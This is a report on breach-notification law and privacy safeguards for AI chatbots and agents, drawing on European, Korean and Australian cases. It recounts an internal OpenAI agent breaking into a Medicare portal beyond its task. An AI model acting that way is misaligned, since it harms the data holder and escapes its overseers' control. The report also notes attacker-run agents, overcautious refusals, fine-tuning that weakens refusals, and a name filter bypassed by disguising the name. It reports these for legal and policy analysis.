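A supplier becomes a controller when it uses the files for its own purposes. Article 28(10) expressly applies this rule to a processor that goes beyond its instructions and decides why and how to process the data. If a supplier copies customers' documents without permission to train its next model, and hackers steal the copies, the supplier must notify the authority directly as the controller of that dataset. The employers should treat the theft as their own breach too, because the payroll data has reached people they never authorised. Under its terms, Microsoft is also a controller for some limited purposes, such as billing, but it promises not to train its general models on customers' data without permission.

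The distinction is less clear for consumer chatbots. When someone uses a personal account, the provider has no instructions from an employer and decides for itself how long to keep the chats and whether to train on them, so it is a controller from the start.

### The payroll file, from discovery to notification

Suppose the employer is in the EU and had locked the payroll folder properly, but an update to the assistant then broke the permission check for some customers.

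| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The supplier's engineers confirm from their logs that the assistant has been giving out files from locked folders. |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The supplier emails the administrators of each affected customer. The employer's 72 hours begin. |
| Tuesday afternoon | The employer disconnects the assistant from the folder and saves its own logs. |
| Wednesday | The logs show that two employees received the payroll file, which covers 180 colleagues. |
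| Thursday | One of them confirms that he deleted it. The other has left the company and does not reply. |
| Friday, 09:00 | The deadline for notifying the authority. |

If only the first employee had received the file, the employer could perhaps have recorded the breach without notifying the authority. But a former employee may still have 180 social security numbers, so the employer should tell the authority what it knows by Friday and report later whether the former employee has deleted the file. It probably has to tell the 180 colleagues as well.

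The file itself was clear evidence, so if the first employee had told his manager about it the week before, the 72 hours would probably have begun then and the employer would already be late. An organisation that gives its staff an assistant therefore needs to tell them where to report a strange answer.

The supplier's faulty update may have affected fifty other customers. Each is the controller of its own files and decides for itself whether to report the breach, so the update could lead to fifty notices, or fewer if some customers only need to record the breach internally. The firm behind the model probably has nothing to report, because its model summarised the text it received and the permission check was part of the supplier's software.

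If the folder had been open to all staff, the supplier would not have sent its email, and its logs might have shown nothing unusual. The employer would have depended on an employee to report the leak.

### When the input is the breach

Employees can also leak personal data to a chatbot. On 1 December 2026 Denmark's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, announced that public bodies and companies had notified it of many such breaches. Its *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) describes staff who had uploaded documents or pasted in citizens' details. Some had used tools that their employer prohibited, while others had used permitted tools but had broken a rule against entering personal data.

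According to B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026), the authority received at least 77 such reports between early 2024 and October 2026, 49 of them in 2026. The figures come from a freedom of information request by the broadcaster TV 2. The monthly rate in 2026 was more than four times that of the previous two years, though some of the increase may come from organisations getting better at noticing and reporting these cases. The data shared included names, national identity numbers and health information. In one case, an employee of an after-school club gave ChatGPT photographs of the children to make "funny football pictures" for the World Cup.

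In each of these cases, the breach occurred when the text reached the chatbot's provider. The definition of a breach covers unauthorised disclosure, and the employer never authorised the provider to receive the text. The employer also has no contract that limits what the provider does with it, so the provider may store it, let its staff review it or use it for training. What the chatbot later says to other users affects the size of the risk but not whether a breach occurred.

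The employer has to notify because it is the controller of the data its employee sent. The chatbot's provider received what a user typed and has suffered no breach. Deleting the conversation and getting the provider to confirm that it has kept no copy would lower the risk. There would normally be nothing to report if the employee had pasted the same text into an assistant that the employer had approved for personal data under a processor contract.

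An employer with no such rule, like a chatbot provider with no safeguards, may have no breach to report, because it has arguably authorised the disclosure. An authority could still penalise the employer for inadequate security and for sharing the data unlawfully.

Most of the Danish organisations had rules and had tried to make staff aware of them. Datatilsynet concluded that such measures alone are often not enough. It will now check whether organisations that handle a lot of personal data add technical measures where possible, and whether they verify that the measures work, for example by logging how staff use AI and doing spot checks. The logs would contain whatever staff typed, so an employer that keeps them would have another set of sensitive files to protect.

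Datatilsynet has so far applied this leniently. In June 2026 it opened a case about the municipality of Kerteminde after press reports. The municipality had limited general AI access on its computers to one tool and had banned the use of personal data in it. Datatilsynet stressed that instructions and bans are generally insufficient and that further technical steps might be necessary, but it closed the case without taking action. Other organisations can read the case as a warning, but Datatilsynet did not say which technical measures would satisfy it.

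### Agents inside and outside the organisation

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions, so it can leak a file by sending it somewhere. If a company's own agent attaches the payroll file to a customer's email, the company is still the controller and must report the mistake as if a clerk had made it. To prepare for such mistakes, controllers have to define and document how much the agent may do alone under the AEPD's guidance of March 2026, according to Letslaw. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026) reports that adding an agent to a process usually changes the data processing enough to require a new compliance review.

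In September 2026, the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales* announced the first breach reported to it in which an attacker had used an AI agent, running on a well-known language model. The agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in successfully. It then searched the application for flaws by itself, found one, and was able to open invoices and change personal data. These details come from the affected organisation's notice, which the AEPD had not yet analysed.

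That organisation owed notice to the AEPD because it was the controller of the data. It may also have had to tell the people concerned, since altering records can harm people, as disclosing them can. The model's provider was neither the organisation's processor nor the controller of its records, so the GDPR's breach rules did not require it to report the breach. The AEPD notes that the use of a particular model does not mean that anyone compromised the model or its provider. Constantin (2026), in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent*, reports that the AEPD expects organisations that hold data to cover AI-supported attacks explicitly in their risk analyses, and that it says procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow.

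The Australian case is harder because the developer itself was running the agent. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The break-in happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia.

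OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the intrusion and the email, and reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told parliament the company should have gone directly to government officials.

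Breach notification law probably did not require OpenAI to send even that email. Australia's Privacy Act puts the duty on the organisation that holds the personal information, which was Services Australia. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information. If the agent accessed none, Services Australia had no privacy breach to report either. The GDPR would give much the same result.

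If the portal had contained patients' records, Services Australia would have had to notify the privacy regulator and the patients. But OpenAI knew about the intrusion for almost a month before the agency did. Breach laws rely on the holder of the data finding out, through its own monitoring or from a processor with a duty to tell it. OpenAI was the intruder, not the agency's processor, and breach laws generally don't require an intruder to warn its victim.

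Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, sees less of a gap. White quotes her saying that AI companies have shown "a bit of a disregard" for existing frameworks, including those on cybersecurity. She is surely right that laws on computer access and security already apply to these companies, but in the quoted remarks she does not identify a rule that would have required OpenAI to alert the agency.

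The Australian government wants to create a duty to report AI incidents. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that AI companies will have to report hacks and that a new regulator will oversee them. However, the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government plans to legislate in 2027. A duty to report such incidents would have applied to OpenAI in August, whether or not its agent had opened any patient records.

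## What have regulators and courts decided so far?

On 20 March 2023, a software fault at OpenAI showed some ChatGPT users parts of other people's accounts. Regulators have examined this leak more closely than any other, and it resembles the stranger's diagnosis in the third example. Authorities in Italy and South Korea penalised the company for failing to report the fault to them, but an Italian court has since annulled the Italian penalty.

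### The March 2023 fault

ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains how the cache returned the wrong person's data. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. A server would send a request through one of them, collect the reply and return the connection to the pool. If the request was cancelled before the server collected the reply, the reply could stay in the connection. The next request to use that connection, possibly for a different user, could then receive that reply.

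The flaw was in redis-py, an open-source software library. The second user usually got an error message, but if the leftover data was of the type the server expected, the server treated it as valid and displayed it. At 1 a.m. California time on 20 March, OpenAI changed its servers in a way that caused many more requests to be cancelled, and the wrong data began to appear.

Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their chat history, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and later found that the fault had also affected payment details. For nine hours, ChatGPT Plus subscribers who opened the subscription page might have seen another subscriber's name, email address and payment address, along with their card's type, expiry date and last four digits. Some confirmation emails also went to the wrong people.

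OpenAI estimated that the fault might have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active in those nine hours, but believed that very few people's details had reached a stranger. It did not estimate how many users had their chat titles exposed, although a title that mentions an illness can reveal more about someone than four digits of a card number. Regulators later used figures of 440 people in Italy and 687 in South Korea, which appear to count only Plus subscribers.

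OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers to fix it and added checks that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. It also used its logs to work out whom to notify.

### From a temporary ban to a €15 million fine

A user reported the fault to OpenAI on the morning of 20 March. OpenAI notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) on 23 March and contacted the users who might be affected the next day. It did not notify Italy's Garante, which opened its investigation after reading press reports (Chiara, 2025).

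On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the breach, it was concerned that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. It was also concerned that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a series of conditions. One was to let people correct personal data that ChatGPT got wrong, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible. Another was to run a public information campaign, whose content the Garante had to approve. OpenAI reported at the end of April that it had met the first seven conditions, although it was still researching how to make corrections.

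The final decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month information campaign. The fine had three parts:

| Violation | Amount |
|---|---:|
| No proof of a legal basis before launch, poor privacy information and no age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the first information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the breach | €320,000 |

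The breach that started the case therefore accounted for about 2% of the fine. The maximum fine for a missed notification would have been about €19 million, based on OpenAI's 2023 turnover of roughly €948 million. The Garante considered the missed notification minor because the breach potentially affected only 440 Italian users and no sensitive data. OpenAI had also reacted quickly and notified an authority, though not the right one.

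OpenAI argued that it had been about to open an Irish subsidiary. It had given the DPC the number of affected users in each country and assumed that the DPC would share this with the other authorities. The Garante answered that the GDPR's one-stop shop, which lets a company deal with a single lead authority, is only for companies established in the EU. OpenAI had no EU establishment on 20 March. The Garante said the company should have notified "all European data protection authorities whose data subjects had been involved", as translated in Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). The EDPB's guidelines on breach notification take the same position.

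The Garante did not explain why the breach posed enough risk to need reporting. It may have thought an explanation unnecessary, because OpenAI had notified Ireland despite rating the risk as low. But without one, the decision does not help operators judge when to report smaller chatbot leaks. The Garante also made no finding that OpenAI's security had been inadequate. Its payment order cites Article 32, on security, but this looks like a slip for Article 33, on notification, because the reasoning deals only with notification.

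The Garante did not decide whether ChatGPT's answers violated the duty of accuracy. It had accused OpenAI of violating that duty, but concluded that any violation was still continuing and sent that part of the case to Ireland. It also left Ireland to judge whether legitimate interests can justify training, but found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis before launching ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At the hearing, OpenAI argued, much as the Hamburg commissioner did, that personal data is "dematerialised" once software has split it into tokens. The Garante recorded the argument without ruling on it.

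### Italy or Ireland?

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the whole decision. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. The judge did not rule on the other nine, one of which concerned the duty to notify the breach.

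The outcome depended on the order of events. OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach, but the DPC did not recognise it as an EU establishment until 15 February 2024, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*. The Garante had opened formal proceedings by then, but it issued the fine more than eight months later.

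The GDPR has no rule on what happens to a pending case when a company establishes itself in the EU, so both sides relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019). Under the opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company creates a main or single establishment before a final decision. But the opinion also says these questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature", meaning violations that last for some time or consist of repeated acts.

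OpenAI read this as covering every case without a final decision, whatever the type of violation. It argued that the Garante's distinction between finished and continuing violations had no basis in the GDPR and would make it hard to predict which authority was in charge. It also argued that the applicable procedural rules were those in force when the Garante issued its decision in November 2024.

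The Garante thought that Ireland had taken over responsibility only for violations still under way in February 2024. In its view, the failure to notify was complete on 23 March 2023, when the 72-hour deadline passed. OpenAI had no lead authority then, so each national authority could act in its own territory. The Garante therefore kept the violations it considered finished and referred the rest to Ireland.

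The judge agreed with OpenAI. She reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the EDPB had mentioned long-lasting violations because a company is more likely to move during one. A final decision also gives a clear cut-off. Under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the merits of a violation to determine which authority was competent, and a company could face different authorities over different parts of one case. The judge added that other authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

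She accepted that the Garante had been entitled to open the case, and she made no finding that OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Because the issue was new, each side paid its own costs.

### Can anyone still act on the old violations?

Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) warns that the ruling may leave no authority able to punish what OpenAI did around the launch. The court explained why Italy lost jurisdiction but not how Ireland could gain it over violations that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. The same problem could arise with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If one authority recognised a DeepSeek subsidiary a month before another fined the company, the fine would be invalid and all pending cases would end.

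The GDPR's wording supports this concern. A lead authority handles cross-border processing, which Article 4(23) defines as processing in the context of a company's establishments in the EU. OpenAI had no EU establishment in March 2023. But the EDPB's opinion says that "every pending proceeding" moves to the new lead authority, which can use the evidence already gathered. This suggests that it can also rule on earlier conduct. A gap in enforcement is possible, but the question will remain open until Ireland takes up one of these violations or a higher court decides the point.

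The judge gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction between finished and continuing violations, so Christakis and Monga's further complaint that the court erased it without examination is unfair. She did not examine which of OpenAI's violations had ended, because on her interpretation it made no difference.

Their criticism has some support elsewhere. The Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) cites a footnote in the report of the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, under which authorities should transfer cases about "continuing or continuous" violations. The Garante had made the same distinction. The Forum's commentator questioned the size of the fine, which was not far below the €20 million imposed on Clearview AI, a face recognition company, but thought the main findings, on legal basis, transparency and age checks, were "difficult to contest on the merits". The commentator did not include the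 finding on breach notification in that assessment.

The EDPB requires a company seeking a new lead authority to prove that its establishment is real and lasting, so a rented mailing address isn't enough. But a large AI company can easily afford a genuine office and may have business reasons to open one anyway.

A single judge issued the judgment at first instance. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted in June that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. No public sign of an appeal had appeared by early December. The Garante says on its website that it has "temporarily removed" the decision because of the judgment. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the dispute over competence.

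### South Korea's penalty for the same fault

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated the March 2023 fault after OpenAI's announcement and press reports, and found that 687 Korean users were among those affected, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. In July 2023 the commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, or $2,829 at the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users* (2023). OpenAI had failed to report the incident within 24 hours, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI compliance*.

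The commission did not think OpenAI had neglected the safeguards normally expected, so it did not penalise the company for poor security. The fault was therefore a reportable breach in Korea but not a security violation. The same outcome is possible under the GDPR.

The Korean fine comes to about $4 per affected user, and the Italian fine for the missed notification to about €727. Neither fine would have mattered much to OpenAI. No one-stop shop applied in Korea, so OpenAI's plans for an Irish office could not affect the Korean commission's power to decide.

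### Iruda and the private messages

The same Korean regulator had already dealt with Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Iruda became controversial in January 2021 because of racist and homophobic replies. Users also reported replies that appeared to include real people's names and addresses.

Iruda's developer, Scatter Lab, trained it on about 9.4 billion private messages from KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. People had submitted these conversations to Scatter Lab's other apps, including one that analysed romantic relationships. The company also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a database, from which Iruda chose its replies. A reply containing an address could therefore be a sentence that someone had once sent to a friend. Iruda could produce it without having memorised it, so this is closer to retrieval than to the recited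 address in the first example.

In April 2021 the commission imposed a penalty of 103.3 million won, about $92,900, on Scatter Lab for eight violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. The commission found that Scatter Lab had used the messages for a purpose people had not agreed to. The earlier apps' terms mentioned developing new services, but users could not have guessed from this that their private conversations would supply a chatbot's replies. Scatter Lab had also left names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training.

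These findings cover the database behind Iruda's replies. The commission does not appear to have ruled that any reply disclosed a specific person's data, or that Scatter Lab should have reported the replies as a breach. It may have seen no need to, since the company was not allowed to use the messages this way at all. The case is a warning to companies that want to build a chatbot on their customers' private messages. It is less useful against a provider that trained on public web pages, because the people named there never gave that provider their data for some other purpose.

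### Grok and the cases waiting in Dublin

In February 2026 Ireland's DPC opened an inquiry into X's Irish company over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok. It is examining whether the company had a legal basis for processing these people's data, built data protection into the product and assessed the risks in advance. The DPC does not appear to have published a decision. The Amsterdam case about the video of a man undressing raised similar issues.

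The dispute that undid the Italian fine is unlikely to arise here, because X already had its EU establishment in Dublin. The inquiry could clarify how far a company must prevent its model from producing harmful content about a real person when a user asks for it. That would also be relevant to false statements, but it may be of little help with memorised text, because a user who requests such content can supply the person's photograph.

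The DPC is also responsible for the accuracy question the Garante sent it and for noyb's two complaints about false answers. Outside the EU, Canada's privacy regulators have also investigated ChatGPT.

### Which questions have answers?

Few regulators or courts have ruled on the merits of a case about a leak through a chatbot, and some of those rulings rest on laws other than data protection law.

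| Question | Ruling on the merits |
|---|---|
| Must a company report a fault that shows users each other's data? | Yes in South Korea. The Garante agreed, but its decision no longer stands. |
| Did the March 2023 fault show that OpenAI's security was inadequate? | South Korea's regulator did not think so. The Garante made no finding. |
| May a developer reuse private messages for a chatbot without proper consent? | No, according to South Korea's regulator. |
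| Can generating a sexualised video of a real person violate the GDPR? | Yes, according to a provisional Dutch ruling. |
| Is a company responsible for its chatbot's false statements? | Yes in several German cases, under other laws. |
| Does a false answer violate the GDPR's duty of accuracy? | None. The EDPB's taskforce gave only preliminary views. |
| Is reciting memorised personal data a reportable breach? | None. |
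| Do a model's weights contain personal data? | None from a court. The EDPB says that it depends on the model. |

The Court of Rome did not decide any of these questions. For now, under its judgment, a company with no establishment in the EU can move a pending case to another authority by setting up a genuine EU establishment before the final decision. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow the judgment.

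The Korean decisions and the Garante's breach finding all concerned data in a cache or database, where investigators could trace it. In the recited-address example, a regulator would first have to establish whether the woman's phone number came from the model's weights, and no published decision shows what evidence would be enough.

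## Which safeguards keep personal data out of answers, and how well do they work?

To keep the woman's address in the first example out of its chatbot's answers, a developer can leave her web page out of the training text, limit what the model memorises, train the model to refuse, or filter the answer. The payroll file and the stranger's diagnosis come from stored data, so protecting them depends more on how the service controls access to that data.

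The EDPB's July draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), lists many of these measures. It covers private companies that scrape the web to train AI or reuse a dataset someone else scraped. The consultation closed on 30 October, and the law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), expects no final version before the end of the year.

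### Leaving pages out

According to the draft, before collecting anything, developers should consider using synthetic (artificially generated) data and define precisely what they need. They should also filter out unnecessary categories of data and avoid websites that inherently contain sensitive information. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) gives bank transactions and platforms used mainly by minors as examples.

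OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) states that the company excludes sites that mainly aggregate personal data. This probably helps the woman more than any other exclusion, because such sites exist to publish details like hers. It does not cover a sports club's newsletter that prints her address. The US privacy group EPIC objects that the EDPB's draft leaves out data brokers who scrape for general resale, so a developer may buy a dataset to which nobody has applied the early measures.

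Developers should also respect website owners' objections to scraping, such as those in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Swiss model whose developers applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to pages collected in earlier years. But the website's owner decides whether to opt out, and the woman may not know that the page exists.

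How much data a developer loses by honoring opt-outs depends on how it treats sites that have expressed no preference. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives figures for MINT-1T, a large collection of images and text. Excluding sites that had opted out would remove about 2% of it. Keeping only sites listed in a database of robots.txt files would remove about 96%.

### Finding and masking personal data

The draft recommends searching the data after collection for identifiable formats, such as phone and social security numbers, and replacing or disguising personal data. A simple program can look for ten digits in a row, but names have no fixed format, so developers also use language models that label each word according to its context.

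OpenAI has released one such detector, Privacy Filter, and uses a fine-tuned version in its own work. The detector assigns each token to one of eight categories, such as private names and addresses, or to none. Developers can then replace the labelled words with placeholders.

Two percentages describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of personal details that it finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. F1 combines them:

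F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

OpenAI reports 98% recall and 94% precision on a synthetic benchmark, for an F1 of 0.96. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the released version on 32 other benchmarks and mostly found much lower scores:

| English test text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General synthetic personal data | 86% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Customer support | 46% | 84% | 0.60 |
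| Financial documents | 64% | 49% | 0.55 |
| Medical text | 32% | 82% | 0.46 |
| Legal text | 31% | 81% | 0.45 |

On the medical text, the filter missed nearly a fifth of the personal details, and about two thirds of its detections were wrong. A detection counted as correct only if it began and ended at exactly the right character, so masking most of an address would count as a miss, though it might still protect the person.

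OpenAI Privacy Filter was much better at finding email addresses (average F1 of 0.78) and phone numbers (0.76) than home addresses (0.49) and names (0.40). For names in encyclopaedic text, it scored 0.40 in English but about 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. That test may exaggerate the weakness, because the filter is supposed to leave public figures' names alone, but this can't explain the gap between languages. In OpenAI's own *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) warn that the filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and that it can mask public bodies and places, which would remove useful facts from the training text.

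Even imperfect masking may help people whose details the filter misses. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on text containing email addresses that each appeared once. They could extract 57 addresses when the text included half of them and 283 when it included all of them. Adding the other addresses also made those already in the text up to about 7.5 times easier to extract.

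### Removing duplicates

Models memorise text far more often when it is repeated in their training data, so developers search for copies and keep only one. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which models trained without this step produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained with it.

Exact matching misses copies with small differences. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) inserted 100-token passages into books, fine-tuned a model on them, and tested whether the probabilities the model gave to passages could be used to tell the inserted ones from new ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.59 for a passage that appeared once and 0.90 for one that appeared ten times. Changing four tokens in each repeated copy lowered the score only to 0.87. Near copies therefore reinforce each other,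 although the model will not necessarily recite a passage just because an attacker can tell it was in the training data.

Length is a bigger problem for contact details because many deduplication programs remove only matches of at least 50 tokens, and an address is much shorter. If 60 newsletters print the woman's address among different articles, all 60 copies can survive. A developer could instead remove every passage that repeats an email address. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) uses this approach as a comparison for its own method, which masks addresses at random to keep the surrounding text.

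### Limiting what one page can teach the model

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. In the usual method, the training program calculates how each example would change the weights and caps the size of that change. It then adds random noise to the combined update.

The guarantee compares two datasets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record. Let *M* be the training procedure, which is random, and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

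Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Including the record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it would be without the record, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. For example, suppose a model trained without the woman's page would have a one in a billion chance of answering a given question with her phone number. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so including the page could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a billion, plus δ.

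Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, even when they counted near copies. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorised some text.

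The loss of performance was large:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. A company selling a general-purpose chatbot would struggle to accept this loss, but the method might suit a narrow tool fine-tuned on patient notes.

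VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. If the woman's address appears in ten sequences, the general guarantee for all ten together has ε = 20 instead of ε = 2. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, that guarantee provides her with practically no assurance. The memorisation test results are more encouraging, but the test checked for passages of 50 tokens and could have missed a phone number.

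Differential privacy can also make false answers more common. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same subjects. For articles about AI, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The noise spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Protecting the woman in the first example this way could therefore make a false accusation like the one in the fourth more likely, although the experiment didn't test accusations.

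Apertus uses a method that needs less computation, the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the error calculation during training. Because the model isn't trained to predict those tokens, it tends to get them wrong when reproducing a memorised passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this suppressed word-for-word recall even of text that appeared 128 times in training. The method offers no mathematical guarantee, and a model can still learn a fact about someone without memorising the sentence that contained it.

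### Teaching a model to refuse or forget

Refusal training uses sample conversations to teach a model to decline certain requests. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, even if it is available online. This training covers the direct question in the recited-address example, but the model must judge from a few words whether someone is a private person and whether the request is harmless. An overcautious model may refuse to give out a member of parliament's office number.

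Refusal training also leaves memorised text in the weights, and further training can make a model reproduce it again. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes models that reproduced more of other authors' work after being fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's books. For Zadie Smith's *On Beauty*, a score for how much of the book they reproduced rose from 4.7 to between 25 and 28, though the longest matching passages remained short. The experiment concerned books, but fine-tuning could plausibly weaken a model's refusal to recite an address in the same way.

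Unlearning is meant to remove the information itself. The most thorough method is to delete the data and retrain the model, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Less expensive methods adjust the existing weights until the unwanted answer becomes unlikely. Nolte and colleagues found that a model adjusted this way can stop giving that answer to one question but still give it when the question is reworded. According to PPC Land, the EDPB accepts in its draft that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" and mentions unlearning as a possible future alternative to retraining.

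Even fully retraining a model without one person's data can expose other people's data. Borkar and colleagues extracted email addresses from their model, deleted those addresses from the training data and retrained it. The retrained model then produced other people's addresses in response to the same 25,000 prompts. They repeated this until no new addresses appeared, which took four rounds. Ordinary variation between training runs did not explain the new leaks. A provider that honours one person's erasure request by retraining therefore needs to test the whole model again.

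Unlearning is poorly suited to the false-crime example, because the provider would have to anticipate every false accusation about the man.

### Filtering the answer

An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It can search for formats such as social security numbers, use a detector like Privacy Filter, or compare the answer with the training text. A filter can catch a detail however it got into the answer, so one that blocks social security numbers might have stopped the payroll file. Comparison with the training text is less reliable, since *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) warns that such filters may miss duplicates.

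Even an accurate filter blocks many harmless answers when leaks are rare. Suppose that 100 answers in a million contain a private address, and that a filter catches 90% of these but also blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 90 leaks and about 10,000 harmless answers, some of which might give a restaurant's address or a charity's phone number. A less sensitive filter would block fewer harmless answers but miss more leaks.

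Most of the harm to the woman comes from strangers learning her address, and a working filter prevents that. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that filters don't reduce the interference with people's rights, on the grounds that their data stays in the weights. Its comparison with search engines is stronger, because a search engine can remove a result for one person and anyone can check that it has gone, whereas a filtered model may still reveal the address in response to a different question.

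### The man ChatGPT would not name

The simplest filter blocks a name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that it displayed an error message and ended the chat, so users had to open a new one. Nobody outside OpenAI knew which David Mayer the block concerned.

Other names had the same effect, including those of law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* found that typing one of these names anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the names of Turley, Zittrain, David Faber and Brian Hood still triggered the error. Guido Scorza, whose name was also blocked, said he had filed a GDPR erasure request, but ZME Science could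 not confirm that this was the reason.

The block appears to have been in the software around the model. A user on OpenAI's forum observed, in a post titled *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, that the model could still process the name in a disguised form. Putting the block outside the model made it easy for OpenAI to add and remove, but also possible to get around.

A name block is crude but effective for someone falsely accused of a crime. It stops every ordinary answer that names him, including false statements nobody has anticipated, but it also stops true ones. A student could not ask ChatGPT about Zittrain's published work, and a voter could not ask about a politician who had obtained a block.

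Blocking a name also harms other people who share it. Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer and would find ChatGPT much harder to use, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Someone could also put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from reading it. A narrower filter might block only statements linking the name to a crime, but it would have to recognise such statements in any wording and distinguish the accused man from a namesake who really was convicted.

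### Controlling stored data

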